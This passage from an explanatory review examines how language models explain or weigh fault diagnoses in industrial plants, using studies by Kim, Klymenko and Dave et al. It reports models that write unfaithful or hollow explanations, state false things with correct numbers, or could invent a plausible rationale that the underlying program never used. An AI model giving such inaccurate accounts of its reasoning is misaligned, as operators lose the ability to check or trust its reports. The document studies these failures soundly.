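With early warning, the students who struggled directed more of their clicks to readings that had set off an alarm (70%, up from 56%) and to readings that carried important information about the fault (89%, up from 78%). Their answers still got worse. An attribution also directs attention to certain readings, so this result gives reason to doubt that highlighting variables is enough. It comes from only 20 people, with two scored tasks under each condition, so the size of the drop in answer quality is very uncertain.

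More than 77% of the students found the warnings helpful, but accuracy did not improve. The warnings would have seemed successful if judged only by a user survey.

### What a direct comparison would need

The formaldehyde studies and the early-warning study cannot show whether interpretable models or post-hoc explanations help operators more. None of their participants saw an attribution, and no study compared a group using an opaque model with a group using an interpretable one. The AI group in the formaldehyde plant received a diagnosis, a recommended action and a forecast together, so the explanation may not have contributed to its faster reactions. In an earlier questionnaire, practitioners rated lists of highlighted variables but did not use them to run a plant.

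Experiments on other kinds of decisions suggest two risks for operators. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Donghwan Kim cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can make people accept an AI's advice whether or not it is correct. Kim also cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), who found that people and AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, especially when the task is to make a decision.

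In a direct comparison, every group would get the same faults and the same diagnoses, some deliberately wrong. One group would see only the diagnosis, another the diagnosis with an attribution, and a third the diagnosis with the part of a Bayesian network that produced it. The Bayesian network and the program explained by attribution would have to be equally accurate, or the experiment would measure the effect of accuracy instead of the effect of the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of faults that participants diagnose correctly, each group would need to make about 290 independent diagnoses. A group of 23 people with three faults each produces 69, and the three from each person aren't independent.

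### When a language model weighs the diagnosis

Companies and researchers increasingly put a language model between the diagnostic program and the operator, because it can combine the program's output with alarms, manuals and maintenance notes and explain the result in plain language. Kim tested whether passing the diagnosis through the language model makes it better or worse.

Kim gave seven language models numerical summaries of 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, each either normal or with one of five disturbances. The models first diagnosed every run on their own. Kim then gave them the same summaries with one added sentence stating the diagnosis of a specialist program, a logistic regression that turns weighted sums of the readings into a probability for each condition. Kim also repeated the first question unchanged to measure how often the answers changed anyway.

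The language models averaged 64.67% on their own and 77.43% when given the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone scored 83.33%, so using it through a language model lowered the score by about six points. The loss came mainly from models keeping wrong answers after seeing a correct diagnosis, which happened in 140 of the 295 cases where the specialist was right and the model had been wrong. In the 99 cases where the model had been right and the specialist was wrong, the model changed to a wrong answer only 15 times.

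Kim then tried to correct this with better instructions:

| What the language model saw | Accuracy | Specialist's corrections missed | Own correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, with a reminder of its own first answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

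Each change made the models less likely to revise their answers. They lost fewer correct answers but missed more corrections, and corrections were much more common than losses. A warning not to defer to software could easily lead an operator with a good program to stick with a mistaken hunch.

The averages also hide that the two models responded to the specialist in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the specialist's correct answers when its own had been wrong, but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers and accepted none of the corrections. A company that replaced one model with the other would change how its system treats evidence, and might not notice because both write fluent explanations.

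Kim chose the specialist from two candidates under rules that required it to make enough mistakes, and disagree with the language models often enough, for the study to work. Someone who could always pick the right one of the two answers would have scored 92.76%, and that large margin partly reflects how the specialist was chosen. The language models reached 78.2% with the other candidate, a random forest that scored 84.0%, so the loss does not depend on which candidate was used. The main test also used a low reasoning setting. In four of the models, a higher setting raised unaided accuracy by 5.2 points but raised accuracy with the specialist by only 2.2 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

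One of Kim's results suggests that an explanation should include physical knowledge connecting each reading to a particular fault. In a separate test on vibrations from damaged bearings, some prompts included the frequencies at which each type of damage makes a bearing vibrate, and the strength of the vibration at those frequencies. With this evidence, the rate at which models abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice fell by about 25 percentage points on average. Sorting the Tennessee Eastman readings by plant section, which only organized the data, had no such benefit. An engineer supplies the same kind of physical knowledge in the rows of a Bayesian network.

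### When a language model only writes the sentence

The obvious response is to take the decision away from the language model. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026), fixed statistical detectors decide whether a single abnormal reading means that the process has changed, the instrument has failed or something has corrupted the value on its way to the screen. A small language model then writes two or three sentences about the decision.

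Software checks the language model's text against six rules before an operator sees it. The text must be in the right format, name the cause the detectors identified, use only numbers from the evidence, recommend a check that suits that cause, assert no other cause, and stay within 80 words. If the text breaks a rule, or the model doesn't respond, the operator sees a standard text instead.

Klymenko tested four models on 260 simulated incidents, running one of the models through two software frameworks. The rules accepted 1,296 of the 1,300 explanations. Klymenko, who designed the system, then read 50 of the accepted explanations and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. Nobody else judged them, and with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. All four unfaithful explanations came from the same model, which had written 20 of the 50. Three of them described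 noisy readings as a constant bias, which technicians treat differently from noise.

Accepted explanations could also be uninformative. The smallest model mostly restated what the cause meant, and only 14% of its explanations included a measurement, compared with 65% for the largest model. Other accepted explanations used a correct number in a false statement. Two gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, but that was how long the detectors needed to reach a decision. The rule accepted these explanations because the number appeared in the evidence.

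There is a strong case for leaving the decision to the detectors, at least with language models of this size. The detectors were right in 90% of the incidents, while the language models, given the same evidence without the verdict, were right in 47% to 59%. But the rules require explanations to agree with the detectors, so in the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong, every accepted explanation stated the wrong cause. An operator would have read a clear, well-formed paragraph supporting that wrong cause, in some cases with real measurements.

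*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes using a language model to explain a diagnosis that engineers can follow. The diagnostic program, PRO-AID, checks a plant's readings against equations for heat, mass and momentum that hold when the plant is healthy. Each fault breaks a particular set of equations, so the set that fails identifies the fault. At a liquid-sodium test facility at Argonne National Laboratory, operators added 10 °C to the reading of one thermometer. About a minute later, five equations had failed, and only a fault in that thermometer matched the pattern. GPT-4 then reported the fault, listed the equations and sensors involved, and answered questions.

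The diagnosis was correct, but GPT-4's answers explained less than they seemed to. When asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 replied that they didn't match the pattern and would have violated different equations. This is true of any fault that the program rules out, and GPT-4 didn't specify the equations. When asked about a neighbouring thermometer, it described readings that were rising and becoming less consistent, and concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The conclusion was right, but an operator could have read the same description as a sign of a fault. The paper reports only one injected fault and no test with operators, and more recent models would probably write better answers. An engineer can at least check the equations behind the diagnosis.

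### One sentence, three sources

Fluent text makes it hard for operators to tell whether an explanation is based on anything they can check. For example, the sentence "The cooling water is probably too warm, because both cooling valves have opened wide" could have three different sources. If it came from the two-valve Bayesian network, an engineer could trace it to a probability of 91% and the table entries behind it. It could also come from an opaque network that used only the reactor valve, with a language model adding the condenser valve because an engineer would expect it. Or the language model may have generated the whole sentence from the readings alone. Klymenko's rules would accept it in all three cases if warm water was the official diagnosis and the evidence mentioned both valves.

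Before language models, the form of an explanation gave operators some indication of how it was produced. A bar chart of contributions looks like the output of a statistical method, and a table of probabilities has entries that operators can see to check. A language model's explanation reads like a colleague's reasoning. People usually assume that colleagues actually used the reasons they give, and they may assume the same of the model.

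An operator can still test the source by setting the condenser valve's reading back to normal and running the diagnosis again. The Bayesian network's probability for warm water would drop to 4%, while the opaque network's answer would stay the same. The test works only if the software reruns the diagnosis. An operator who asks only the language model may get the answer an engineer would give, regardless of what the diagnostic program would have done.
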